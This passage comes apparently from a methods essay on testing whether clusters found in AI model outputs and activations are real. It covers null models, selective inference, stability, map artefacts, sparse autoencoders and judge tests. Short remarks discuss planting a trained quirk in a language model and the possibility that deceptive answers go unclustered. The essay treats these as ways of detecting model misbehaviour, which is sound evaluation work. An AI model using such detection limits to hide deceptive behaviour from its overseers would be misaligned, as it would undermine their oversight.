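The index is the average of each cluster's highest R, and lower is better. In the first section's example, the answers of 1, 2 and 3 tokens lie an average of 0.67 tokens from their centre, as do those of 10, 11 and 12 tokens. The centres are 9 tokens apart, so the index is 1.33/9, or 0.15.

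Both scores favour compact clusters. Suppose 50 answers sit at a single point and 50 others form an evenly spaced ring around it, with a radius of 10. Each answer on the ring is 10 from the central group but about 13 on average from the other ring answers, so its silhouette is −0.23. The two groups also have the same centre, so the Davies–Bouldin index is infinite, its worst possible value, even though the grouping is correct.

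The gap statistic brings in a comparison with data that have no clusters. If W is the total squared distance of cases from their cluster centres, then for k clusters

gap(k) = average log W for evenly spread random data − log W for the real data

A large gap means that the real data form tighter clusters than evenly spread data would. The gap statistic can point to a single cluster, unlike the silhouette, which needs at least two. But it still measures distance from a centre, and it depends on evenly spread data being a fair comparison.

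None of these scores allows a fair comparison between different representations of the same cases. In an earlier example, two kinds of answer differed by 5 along one direction among 4,000 activations. Grouping them correctly gives a silhouette of about 0.73 along that direction but 0.002 over all the activations. Squaring the distances also changes the score. A case at distance 1 from its own cluster and 2 from the next has a silhouette of 0.5, but the squared distances, 1 and 4, give 0.75. One layer or embedding may therefore have a higher silhouette than another only because of how the distances are measured.

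### Using the same data twice

Draw 100 numbers from one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then split them at 0. The two halves average about −0.8 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each. A t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

There is only one group, but this t looks like overwhelming evidence for two, because researchers usually treat a t above 2 as significant. More data makes the error worse, so with 1,000 numbers t would be about 42. The test assumes that someone defined the groups without looking at the numbers, but here the groups came from the numbers.

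Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, show that finding the clusters in one half of the data and testing them on the other half doesn't solve the problem. In the bell-curve example, the first 50 numbers would put the boundary near 0. The other 50 would then fall on either side of it, and the two groups would differ with a t of about 9. This happens because the values of those 50 numbers still decide which cluster they join, even though they had no part in choosing the boundary.

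Sample splitting works when the quantity being tested isn't used to assign cases to clusters. For example, an analyst can use fresh runs to check whether one model dominates a region of a behaviour map, because an action's place on the map doesn't depend on the model's name.

Gao and colleagues instead correct the test itself, an approach called selective inference. Their p-value is the probability that the difference between the averages would be at least this large if the true means were equal, considering only datasets in which the algorithm would return these same two clusters.

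To calculate it, they move the two clusters closer together or farther apart along the line between their averages while holding everything else fixed. They then find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same clusters, and compare the observed distance only with those.

Suppose the data have two columns with a noise standard deviation of 1, and two clusters of 20 cases have averages 2 apart. For groups defined in advance, the probability of a distance of at least x is exp(−x²/0.2), which is 2 × 10⁻⁹ for x = 2. If the algorithm returns these clusters only at distances of 1.9 or more, the selective p-value is

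exp(−2²/0.2) / exp(−1.9²/0.2) = 0.14

The clusters are then no further apart than one would expect, given that the algorithm found them. If the algorithm still found them at distances down to 1, the p-value would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, which would be strong evidence of a difference.

Gao and colleagues tried the selective test on 600 blood cells of a single type, memory T cells, which an algorithm had divided into three clusters. The ordinary test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of clusters, while the selective test gave 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. On 200 cells from each of three types, the selective p-values were all below 10⁻²⁷.

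The test can miss real differences. On the bill and flipper lengths of 107 female penguins, it correctly found no difference between two clusters of the same species (p = 0.59, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary test). But it also gave p-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that contained different species. The observed distance between the clusters in each of these pairs was close to the smallest at which the algorithm would still return them.

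The test also assumes that the cases are independent and that the noise is normally distributed, with a size the analyst knows. Overestimating the noise is safe but weakens the test. Consecutive steps of an agent run are not independent, and activations have thousands of correlated columns whose noise would be hard to estimate.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the approach to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts it to test one feature at a time. For other algorithms, Gao and colleagues suggest simulating many distances and rerunning the clustering at each.

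Even a valid rejection doesn't show that the groups are separate, because the test only checks whether two means are equal. If a model's answers range continuously from cautious to confident, the two ends have different means, so the test should reject equality even though the answers don't form separate clusters.

### Null data need their own clusters

A null model can test a whole clustering instead of one pair of clusters. The analyst generates data without the structure in question, runs the complete analysis on them, and records the score. After repeating this many times, the p-value is

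p = (1 + number of null scores at least as good as the real one) / (1 + number of null datasets)

With 99 null datasets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which is often enough.

The analyst should rerun the clustering on each null dataset. Reusing the labels from the real data, as Saban did in testing FailureScope, gives the real data an advantage even if the clusters are false. The same applies to every other choice the analyst made. An analyst who tried six weights and reported the best result should try the same six on each null dataset and keep the best result each time.

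The choice of null data matters just as much. Suppose two columns have a correlation of 0.9 and form a single long, bell-shaped cloud. K-means with two clusters cuts it across the middle, which removes 60% of the total squared distance from the centre. Three kinds of null data give different results:

| Null data | What they preserve | Squared distance removed by two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly over a square | The range of each column | 38% |
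| Each column shuffled separately | The values in each column | 32% |
| Draws from a bell-shaped cloud with the same correlation | The spread and the correlation | 60% |

Comparing the data with evenly spread points or shuffled columns would lead the analyst to announce clusters, although the data form a single group. The shuffled columns lack only the data's correlation, while the evenly spread points also lack the bell shape. The third null model gives the right answer here, but it could wrongly suggest clusters in a single group with a long tail, such as response times, because rejecting a null model shows only that the data differ from it in some way.

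A permutation test can also account for a search through many candidate groups. In the confidence example, the analyst would repeatedly shuffle the errors among the 400 answers, recalculate the gap in error rates for every candidate group, and record the largest gap after each shuffle. Among the 499,500 pairwise products of 1,000 yes-or-no columns, a few hundred would have a gap of at least 15 percentage points by chance. The largest would typically be about 20 points, so the 30-point gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers would still stand out.

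### Shuffling one source against another

With several sources, the analyst can test the link between them by randomly shuffling which activations go with which outputs. This leaves each list of activations and each output intact. Saban's shuffle instead moved each model's results separately, which also broke up the pass/fail source itself.

Suppose 200 answers fall evenly into two wording clusters and evenly into two activation clusters. If the two groupings are independent, about 50 answers should be in the first cluster of both. The actual count is 60. Fewer than 1% of random shuffles of the activation labels would produce a count at least that far from 50, so the groupings are probably related.

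If each source was clustered separately, the analyst only has to repeat the count for this test, because shuffling whole rows doesn't change the clusters within either source. But a method that clusters the sources together, such as similarity network fusion or clustering a joined table, has to run again on every shuffled dataset.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2019), in *Are Clusterings of Multiple Data Views Independent?*, developed a more careful test of whether the clusters in different sources are related. They fit a mixture model to each source, which gives every case a probability of belonging to each cluster. They estimate the table of joint cluster probabilities and measure how much better it explains the data than independence does. Using probabilities helps most when clusters overlap or there are few cases. They compute the p-value by shuffling because the standard formula is unreliable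 here. In their simulations, false positives stayed close to the intended 5% even with the wrong number of clusters.

They also report the relationship's strength as an "effective rank", the sum of the probability table's singular values divided by the largest one. It is 1 when the groupings are independent. In the example with 60 shared answers, the singular values are 0.5 and 0.1, so the effective rank is 1.2. It would be 2 if the two groupings were identical.

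Gao and colleagues applied the test to a health study of 108 people. Groupings based on clinical measurements at the first and third visits were clearly related, with an effective rank of 1.63 out of 2. The same was true of proteins (1.90 out of 5) and, more weakly, of metabolites, the small molecules involved in metabolism (1.2 out of 3). There was at best modest evidence that different kinds of measurement shared a grouping at the same visit. The researchers therefore warn against forcing these kinds of data into one consensus clustering. They add that sources may appear unrelated because they measure different things or because the data are too noisy to show a relation.

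*Co-Clustering Multi-View Data Using the Latent Block Model* (2024) uses a similar permutation test before applying a method that groups the columns as well as the cases.

A significant result means that two groupings are related, but not that combining the sources reveals anything new. Identical groupings give the strongest possible result, even though either source alone would have been enough. To look for groups that are visible only when the sources are combined, the analyst should cluster the real pairs together and compare the result with joint clusterings of shuffled pairs. If two independent sources each contain two clusters, the joined table will contain four, and so will the shuffled version, because those clusters don't depend on the pairing. In the earlier example of two scores that form an X, shuffling destroys the X because that pattern does depend on the pairing.

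If the sources are independent, shuffled pairs follow the same distribution as real ones, so no test that uses only those two sources can detect a relational group. Disagreement between stated and internal confidence is such a case, so finding it required a third source, the errors.

### Why stable clusters can be false

Many analysts look for clusters that survive small changes to the data. To measure this, they need a score for the agreement between two groupings. The adjusted Rand index counts the pairs of cases that both groupings put together and corrects for chance:

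ARI = (shared pairs − expected shared pairs) / (maximum shared pairs − expected shared pairs)

For the six answers A to F in the section on fusion, clustering by wording gave ABC and DEF, while clustering by activations gave AB and CDEF. The wording clusters put 6 of the 15 pairs together, and the activation clusters put 7 together. They share 4 pairs: AB, DE, DF and EF. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, and the formula takes the average of 6 and 7, which is 6.5, as the maximum. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. Agreement looks much higher without the correction for chance, at 67% of pairs.

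von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the ways to create the changed data. An analyst can draw random subsets of the cases, add noise, or project the data onto random directions. Changes that are too large destroy real clusters, while changes that are too small make anything look stable. Instability also tends to rise with the number of clusters even in data that have none, so some researchers divide it by the instability of null data. In 2010, von Luxburg knew of no thorough comparison of these procedures.

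As well as resampling the cases, an analyst studying an AI system should vary the random seeds, the layer and the weights, and leave out each data source in turn. Drawing new answers from the model would be a better test than taking subsets of the same 500 answers.

Unstable clusters are suspect, but clusters can also be very stable when the data has no real groups, especially in a large dataset. Suppose an analyst draws two separate samples of 1,000 numbers from the single bell curve described earlier and runs k-means with two clusters on each. Both boundaries fall near 0, and they would assign only about 2% of cases differently, which gives an adjusted Rand index of about 0.91. The disagreement shrinks with the square root of the sample size, from roughly 7% with 100 numbers to less than 1% with 10,000.

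Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved a general version of this in 2006. If k-means always found the best solution, then with enough data it would be stable whenever there was a single best solution, even with the wrong number of clusters. For example, if the data contained three clusters, two of them close together, the algorithm with k = 2 would merge the close pair every time.

Von Luxburg regards this result as partly an artefact of the idealised algorithm. Real k-means starts from random centres and can get stuck in different solutions. With two well-separated bell curves and k = 3, it splits one curve in about half of runs and the other in the rest, so instability correctly indicates that k is too large. If k is too small, the result can be stable or unstable depending on details of the data. She considers stability a promising way to choose k when the data have a few compact, well-separated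 clusters, perhaps around 10 rather than 100.

Analysts should usually run k-means many times and keep the best result. But this brings the algorithm closer to the idealised one and can remove the instability they could have used as a warning sign.

Consensus clustering has the same weakness when its groupings come from random subsets of one dataset. For the bell curve, cases well below 0 would almost always be grouped with each other and almost never with cases well above 0, so the table of pair counts would show two clear blocks. In 2014, Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues found that consensus clustering could produce apparently stable clusters from simulated data that had none. The remedy is again to compare the result with suitable null data of the same size.

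### Clusters created by the map

Some analysts judge clusters by eye on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE or UMAP, or run the clustering algorithm on the map's coordinates. Both methods are designed to keep close neighbours together, but they distort other features of the data.

At most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another. If ten clusters of activations are all equally far apart, any flat map will show some closer together than others, so the gaps between clusters on the map can be meaningless.

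Cluster sizes on a t-SNE map are also unreliable. For each case, t-SNE calculates the similarity of every other case from exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two. It sets σ separately for each case so that every case has about the same effective number of neighbours. If a group became twice as spread out, its σ values would also double and the similarities within it would stay the same, so the map would draw it at about the same size. This also affects Hodoscope's density differences. Comparing two models at the same point on the map is fair, but a behaviour's density partly depends on how much area t-SNE gives it.

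UMAP can hide how isolated a case is. It links a case to a neighbour with strength exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance between them, ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and σ is a scale set for each case. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a strength of 1, however far away it is. Among the seven answers in the first section, the 100-token answer is 88 tokens longer than its nearest neighbour, yet UMAP would link the two as strongly as answers that differ by one token. HDBSCAN left the long answer out of both clusters, but might include it if run on UMAP's coordinates.

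These methods can also break a single random cloud into apparent clumps when the neighbourhood setting is small. An analyst can check for this by running null data through the same projection and clustering. Clustering the original data and using the map only for display also helps. A cluster that appears only on the map and changes when the seed or neighbourhood size changes is probably an artefact.

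### What an untrained network shows

Clusters in activations can be real features of the data without reflecting anything the network learned. Plate objected that Elman's word classes might have appeared in an untrained network too. Running the same analysis on an untrained network tests this directly.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made randomised copies of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, and in others they kept the original word embeddings and randomised the rest. They also tested each model as it was before training began.

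Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every trained and randomised version of the models and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the feature. In the largest model, the AUCs for trained and randomised versions overlapped. A control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared scored near chance. So a feature can have a convincing explanation even if the network has learned nothing.

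Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the trained models from the randomised ones, the entropy of the words that activated each feature. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to only one word and higher for one that responds to many. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised models, whose features mostly responded to one or a few words. The researchers suggest that random networks may simply preserve patterns already in the text.

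The similarity does not hold for every model. Randomised versions of the smallest models had lower explanation scores than the trained ones. Earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random networks for one-layer language models and chess models.

An analyst can use this control for clustering too. A randomised copy of the model can't generate sensible answers, so the analyst should run it on the trained model's answers. If the copy's activations form the same clusters, those clusters are poor evidence of learned behaviour. They may still be real and useful, but the text alone could explain them.

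### Features that depend on the seed

A further problem for clusters based on sparse features is that retraining the autoencoder can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights and matching by output weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each.

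For a layer of Pythia-160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others.

Overlap was lower in larger autoencoders and higher after longer training. It was also lower in TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, than in older designs that penalise total activity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap with smaller autoencoders of an older design.

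Features that appear under only one seed can still be meaningful. One such feature had a similarity of only 0.10 to its match in the other autoencoder. It responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features have weak effects individually, but together they reflect a small set of directions that recurs across seeds. Each autoencoder divides up those directions differently.

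Clusters based on tags can depend on which autoencoder supplies the tags. Suppose two answers lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a plane. One autoencoder has a feature along each axis, so the answers share no tags and their Jaccard similarity is 0. Another has features at 45 degrees above and below the first axis, and sets negative values to zero. The first answer activates both of these features and the second activates one, so their similarity is 0.5. The distance between the answers is 1.41 in both cases. An analyst who uses sparse features should therefore repeat the clustering with another autoencoder. If the clusters change, distances between the activations that the autoencoders reconstruct may give a more consistent result.

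### The source kept out of the clustering

Agreement with a data source that the clustering never used can be much better evidence than any internal score. The analyst must also not use that source to make any decision about the clustering. If an analyst picks the number of clusters that best separates response times, response time can no longer serve as a check.

Agreement between two kinds of data may show only a gradual relationship. Suppose a score computed from the activations follows a single bell curve over 100 answers and has a correlation of 0.5 with response time. Splitting the score at its average creates two clusters whose response times differ by 0.8 standard deviations, with a t of about 4.4. This difference is evidence that the score is related to response time, but not that there are two groups. The analyst can test for groups by checking how response time changes with the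 score within each cluster. If it still rises at the same rate as in the full data, a gradient explains the data just as well. If it is flat within both clusters and jumps between them, separate groups are more plausible.

A shared cause can also produce agreement. Suppose 200 agent runs come equally from a hard task, which fails 50% of the time, and an easy task, which fails 10% of the time. The first cluster contains 80 hard runs and 20 easy ones, while the second contains the reverse. Within each task, the clusters make no difference to the failure rate:

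| | Hard task | Easy task | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 40 failed of 80 | 2 failed of 20 | 42 of 100 |
| Second cluster | 10 failed of 20 | 8 failed of 80 | 18 of 100 |

The overall gap of 24 percentage points is almost four times its standard error. If the analyst shuffles outcomes among all the runs, a gap that large hardly ever occurs, so the clusters seem to predict failure. But if the analyst shuffles outcomes only within each task, the average gap is still 24 points, which means the task explains all of the observed gap.

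The same restricted shuffle is useful when testing whether two sources are related. Wording and activations both depend on the question's topic, so a test that shuffles answers across questions will nearly always find a relationship. Shuffling only among answers to the same question rules out the topic as the explanation. In the health study, Gao and colleagues adjusted every measurement for gender, one shared cause, before clustering the participants.

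The aim is to remove only the shared causes that are already known, such as the task, the answer's length or the logging software. Removing every shared cause would also remove real groups, because a real group is itself a shared cause. For example, if a hidden shortcut makes a model answer quickly and also changes its wording, the shortcut is what the analyst wants to find. Controlling for length might also remove the shortcut if its main effect is to make answers shorter, so it helps to report the result both with and without the adjustment.

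Restricted shuffling can't control for causes that nobody recorded, but changing the system sometimes can. For example, task difficulty can't easily explain why MiniMax-M2.5 slowed down after the Commit0 fix, because the fix changed only the access to the old code.

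## Testing whether the clusters mean anything

A cluster can pass a test against a fair null model, agree with a data source held out of the clustering, and still have a misleading name or be useless. To test what a cluster means, an analyst has to make a claim about it, such as "in these answers the model is guessing", and check that claim. The weakest checks only establish whether the members look alike, while the strongest test whether the claim predicts new cases or the effects of changing the system.

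### Can a judge recognise the members?

In a decoy test, a judge sees members of one cluster alongside decoys from elsewhere and has to tell them apart. A researcher ran such a test in September 2026 on activations from layer 20 of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The data covered almost 25 million tokens, each in its context. K-means formed 64 clusters, and repeated splitting turned these into 2,048.

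Each trial compared two sets of 20 passages. One set held the passages that best matched a single cluster, and the other held one passage from each of 20 other clusters. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to pick the set that came from a single cluster, so guessing would be right half the time. It was right in about 97% of 500 trials. For features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right about 79% of the time.

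The author points out that the examples for clusters were selected much more strictly than those for sparse features. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 candidate passages, so the judge saw only the best 0.01%. Each sparse feature had about 39 candidates, so the top 20 made up half of them and included many weak activations, which often have no clear theme. Drawing passages at random from each cluster and each feature would be a fairer comparison.

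Using only the best examples also makes the 97% hard to interpret. Suppose a cluster of 1,000 tokens has 50 drug names near its centre and 950 unrelated words further out. The 20 tokens closest to the centre would all be drug names, so a judge would recognise the cluster easily, although "drug names" describes only 5% of it.

A judge can also recognise a cluster because the same word keeps appearing in it. Heap and colleagues found that the features of randomised networks mostly respond to one or a few words, so a network that has learned nothing might pass this test too. The author leaves a comparison with randomised networks to future work. Some clusters did depend on context. For example, the word "in" had separate clusters for medical text, for the start of a sentence and for positions after a verb.

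Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, used human judges to test their clusters. Their system, ProbeLLM, writes test questions, collects those that a language model gets wrong, and clusters these failures with HDBSCAN. Five annotators looked at sets containing four failures from one cluster and an intruder from another. They picked the intruder 93% of the time, whereas guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

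The researchers tried to match the intruder's topic and difficulty to the other questions, but this wasn't always possible. A chemistry question is easy to spot among four history questions even if the model made the same kind of mistake in all five. This is a problem because Huang and colleagues want clusters that reflect how a model fails and not just what the question is about, which is why they embed each question together with a description of the error. Even so, one cluster they highlight for GPT-5.2 is about "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", a topic rather than a type of mistake.

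### Does the description fit new cases?

Automatic labels usually come from a language model that has seen some of a cluster's members. Those members show what the cluster's cases have in common, but not how they differ from cases outside it. ProbeLLM therefore gives the labelling model a few failures from the centre of the cluster and some from its edge, with each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly.

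Suppose the central failures are all on questions about the number of days between two dates. If the model gets similar questions right unless the interval includes 29 February, "miscounts across leap days" is a better label than the obvious "fails at date arithmetic".

The annotators gave ProbeLLM's labels average scores of 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness. They rated each label while looking at failures from its own cluster, so these scores don't show whether a label would exclude similar questions that the model gets right.

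To test that, someone could apply the labels to 50 failures that the labelling model never saw and 50 similar successes:

| Label | Failures matched | Successes matched | Share of matches that are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fails at date arithmetic" | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 53% |
| "Miscounts across leap days" | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 89% |

In this invented example, the broad label covers more of the failures but barely helps predict them, because half of the questions are failures anyway.

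The labels also leave out many failures. HDBSCAN left 32% to 51% of failures unclustered across five models for which the paper gives figures.

A label should also mean the same thing to different people. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, tested this for written definitions of text features. These were not clusters, but a cluster label has to meet the same requirement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

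κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each say "yes" to 10% of texts, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts. For definitions that had passed a check for agreement between two language models, the average kappa was 0.69 on a sarcasm task and 0.68 on a task about science and technology news. For concepts from an earlier method without this check, the averages were 0.27 and 0.45.

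Agreement between language models is still a poor substitute for agreement between people. For five of the news features that required more than matching words, average kappa was 0.75 between two language models and 0.39 between people. Five features is a small sample, but models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes. If one language model approves a label that another wrote, that is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct.

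Wang and colleagues also warn against features that merely restate the outcome. When the task was to identify sports news, one concept from the earlier method was "mention of athlete or sports team", which had a correlation of 0.94 with the correct answer. A failure cluster labelled "gives incorrect answers" would have the same defect, because everyone could apply the label but it wouldn't explain the failures.

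### Do the groups help people understand a model?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups of errors lead people to correct conclusions. They trained an image model to detect everyday objects and grouped its errors with two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Both combine several kinds of data. PlaneSpot clusters a two-dimensional projection of the model's last layer together with the model's confidence.

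Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images. Some groups came from the algorithms, and others were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the student described a kind of image on which the model seemed to do badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers looked for up to 40 images that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. They could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the others had fewer than 15 matching images.

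| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fit the student's description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The 35% for random errors is a useful baseline because it is how often people reach a correct description without any clustering.

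Descriptions were no more accurate for groups whose pictures had more in common. The number of pictures that fit a description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fit, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for groups with many errors. Suppose the model misses the broccoli in 40 of 200 pictures of broccoli on pizza, which is the same 20% error rate as for broccoli in general. An algorithm could put 20 of those 40 errors in one group. Every picture in the group would show broccoli on pizza, and the model would be wrong on all of them, even though it is no worse at detecting broccoli on pizza than broccoli in general.

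People also interpreted the same group differently. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the algorithms' groups and all different for 30%.

This was a small study of an image model that is now old. Bauer and colleagues' 2026 robot study went further by measuring the decisions people made. Neither study tested whether people form correct beliefs about a language model.

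### Can the method find groups that someone planted?

In ordinary data, nobody knows which groups a method has missed. Researchers can instead build known groups into a system and check whether the method finds them.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb and colleagues, 2022) tests discovery methods on image models with known blind spots, which are kinds of image on which a model fails. Its test, SpotCheck, generates simple artificial images and trains a model to say whether an image contains a square, but with planted blind spots, such as images with a certain background or object colour. The researchers can then count how many planted blind spots a method finds and how many of its reported groups are false.

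*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) repeated this test. According to the paper, Plumb and colleagues had found that existing methods performed poorly when a model had several blind spots, and that their own method, PlaneSpot, did better. But on the photographs in Johnson's study, PlaneSpot's groups led to correct descriptions less often than Domino's, although the difference could be due to chance.

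Success with planted groups may not carry over to real ones. The artificial images vary in far fewer ways than photographs or conversations do, and a planted fault may be much more consistent than a natural one. The people running the test also know the number and sizes of the groups, so they can choose settings that suit those groups. The test can also understate how well a method works, because a trained model can have accidental weaknesses besides the planted ones, and the test would wrongly count these as false discoveries if the method found them.

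Researchers can also plant a difference without training a model. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) describes a test for methods that compare image generators. A language model writes pairs of prompts in which only one prompt mentions a chosen visual attribute, and the same generator makes images from both. The attribute is then a known difference between the two sets of images. But the language model has to put the attribute into words, so the test can't show whether a method would find a difference that is hard to describe.

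A researcher could test the clustering by training a language model to have a quirk, such as recommending a particular programming language whenever a user mentions a deadline. The clustering would have to isolate those answers without any information about the quirk. Finding a quirk that appears in 90% of relevant answers is weak evidence that the clustering would find a natural habit that appears in 5%. The researcher would learn more by training versions of the model that show the quirk at different rates and reporting the lowest rate at which the clustering finds it.

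### The most prominent feature may be the wrong one

Planting can also show when a method finds something other than what the researchers want. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) examined methods for finding a language model's knowledge from structure in its activations, without labels.

These methods give the model each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. They compare the activations for the two versions and sort the questions into two groups, which are supposed to separate the questions by their correct answer. In one test, the question was whether a film review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, k-means and a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, recovered the correct answers well.

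The researchers then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Both methods mostly sorted the reviews by that word, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance (50%). The same thing happened with a more realistic distraction, a sentence giving the randomly assigned opinion of a character called Alice. The methods recovered Alice's opinion.

Suppose two unrelated properties each divide the cases in half. One shifts the activations by 3 units either way along one direction, and the other by 2 units either way along another. Splitting on the larger shift reduces the average squared distance to the centre by 3² = 9, while splitting on the smaller one reduces it by 2² = 4. With two clusters, k-means will therefore tend to split on the larger shift, even if only the smaller one has anything to do with truth.

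Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, was meant to avoid this by requiring the scores to behave like probabilities. If p₊ is the score when the prompt ends in "yes" and p₋ the score when it ends in "no", the method minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is 0 when the two scores add up to 1. The second pushes one of the scores towards 0, which keeps the method from assigning 0.5 to both.

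Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy this condition perfectly. Suppose p₊ is 1 and p₋ is 0 for every "Banana" question, and the reverse for every "Shed" question. The scores always add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms are 0, although the scores have nothing to do with truth. They also prove that any solution can be changed to give an arbitrary set of answers without making the total worse.

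These proofs show that wrong solutions exist, but not that training will find them. In the experiment, contrast-consistent search found the "Banana" solution in many runs but not all, though the runs differed only in their random starting values.

Future methods could require more than consistency between "yes" and "no", but Farquhar and colleagues argue that extra conditions might still pick out a simulated person's beliefs instead of the model's own knowledge, because a language model can simulate people with consistent beliefs. Burns has suggested that only a few features would meet such conditions, so researchers could list them all and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet probably requires a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

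Their results also show that a distraction doesn't always determine what the methods find. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies, but didn't state her answer to the final question. Almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search followed Alice on companies, while k-means and PCA mostly gave the correct topic. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinions, a plot of the activations showed smaller groups for positive and negative reviews inside the two groups for her opinion. An analyst could probably have found these smaller groups by clustering again within each group, but would still have needed other evidence to know which split reflected the reviews.

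The objection matters less for open-ended discovery, because the analyst isn't looking for a particular property and an unexpected prominent feature may be worth knowing about. But it limits what the analyst can conclude when a cluster is missing. If no cluster of deceptive answers appears, deception may be absent, or another property may have a larger effect on the activations.

Combining sources doesn't solve this, because "Banana" appears in the prompt and also affects the activations, so the two sources would agree on it. Comparing groups, as Hodoscope does, can help by cancelling out features that are equally common in both, but this also cancels out any misbehaviour the groups share.

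### Do the clusters predict new cases?

If a cluster reflects a lasting habit, its description should help predict cases that weren't used to form or name it. Saban tested FailureScope this way, leaving out one model at a time. The prediction also has to beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that models fail more often on difficult questions.

Huang and colleagues compare ProbeLLM's clusters across generations of models, which is not quite a test of prediction. They found 16 failure clusters for GPT-3.5 and five for GPT-5.2, while the average error rate fell from 75% to 29%. They conclude that whole categories of weakness have disappeared in newer models.

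Having fewer failures to cluster could produce the same result. For four models whose cluster sizes the paper gives, the average cluster contains 11 to 14 failures, whether the model has 10 clusters or 19. The number of clusters may therefore mostly reflect the number of failures. The pattern is also weaker in the Mistral family, where the error rate fell from 81% to 57% but the oldest and newest models both had 16 clusters.

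ProbeLLM also adapts its questions to each model, so different models get different questions. A more direct test would be to take a label from the old model, write new questions that match it and similar ones that don't, and run the new model on both sets. If the new model fails equally often on both, either it does not share the weakness or the label was wrong.

The researchers also trained models on questions they had failed, mixed with some they had answered correctly. The models improved on a set of difficult questions, with the best results from about 150 to 200 training examples, and their performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. This suggests that the failures are useful for training, but the experiment didn't compare examples chosen using clusters with examples chosen without them, so it doesn't show whether the clusters helped.

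Dunlap's method, VibeCheck, looks for qualities on which two models' answers differ, such as friendliness or formality. Language models judge which answer has more of each quality, and the method then tests how well these judgements predict which answer users preferred. These qualities are scales rather than clusters, but researchers could test a cluster's description the same way.

A cluster description that predicts well in one setting may fail in another. In a comparison of Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, users tended to prefer humorous answers for writing tasks but dislike them for science and technology tasks. An analyst should therefore test a cluster on the kind of task it will be used for.

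### What changing the supposed cause can prove

Prediction can't always distinguish between two explanations of the same cluster. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the feature they call Alice's opinion may not represent an opinion. Her opinion contains the word "positive" or "negative", and so does the answer that ends the prompt. The activations might only record whether those two words match, and every prompt in the experiment fits both explanations.

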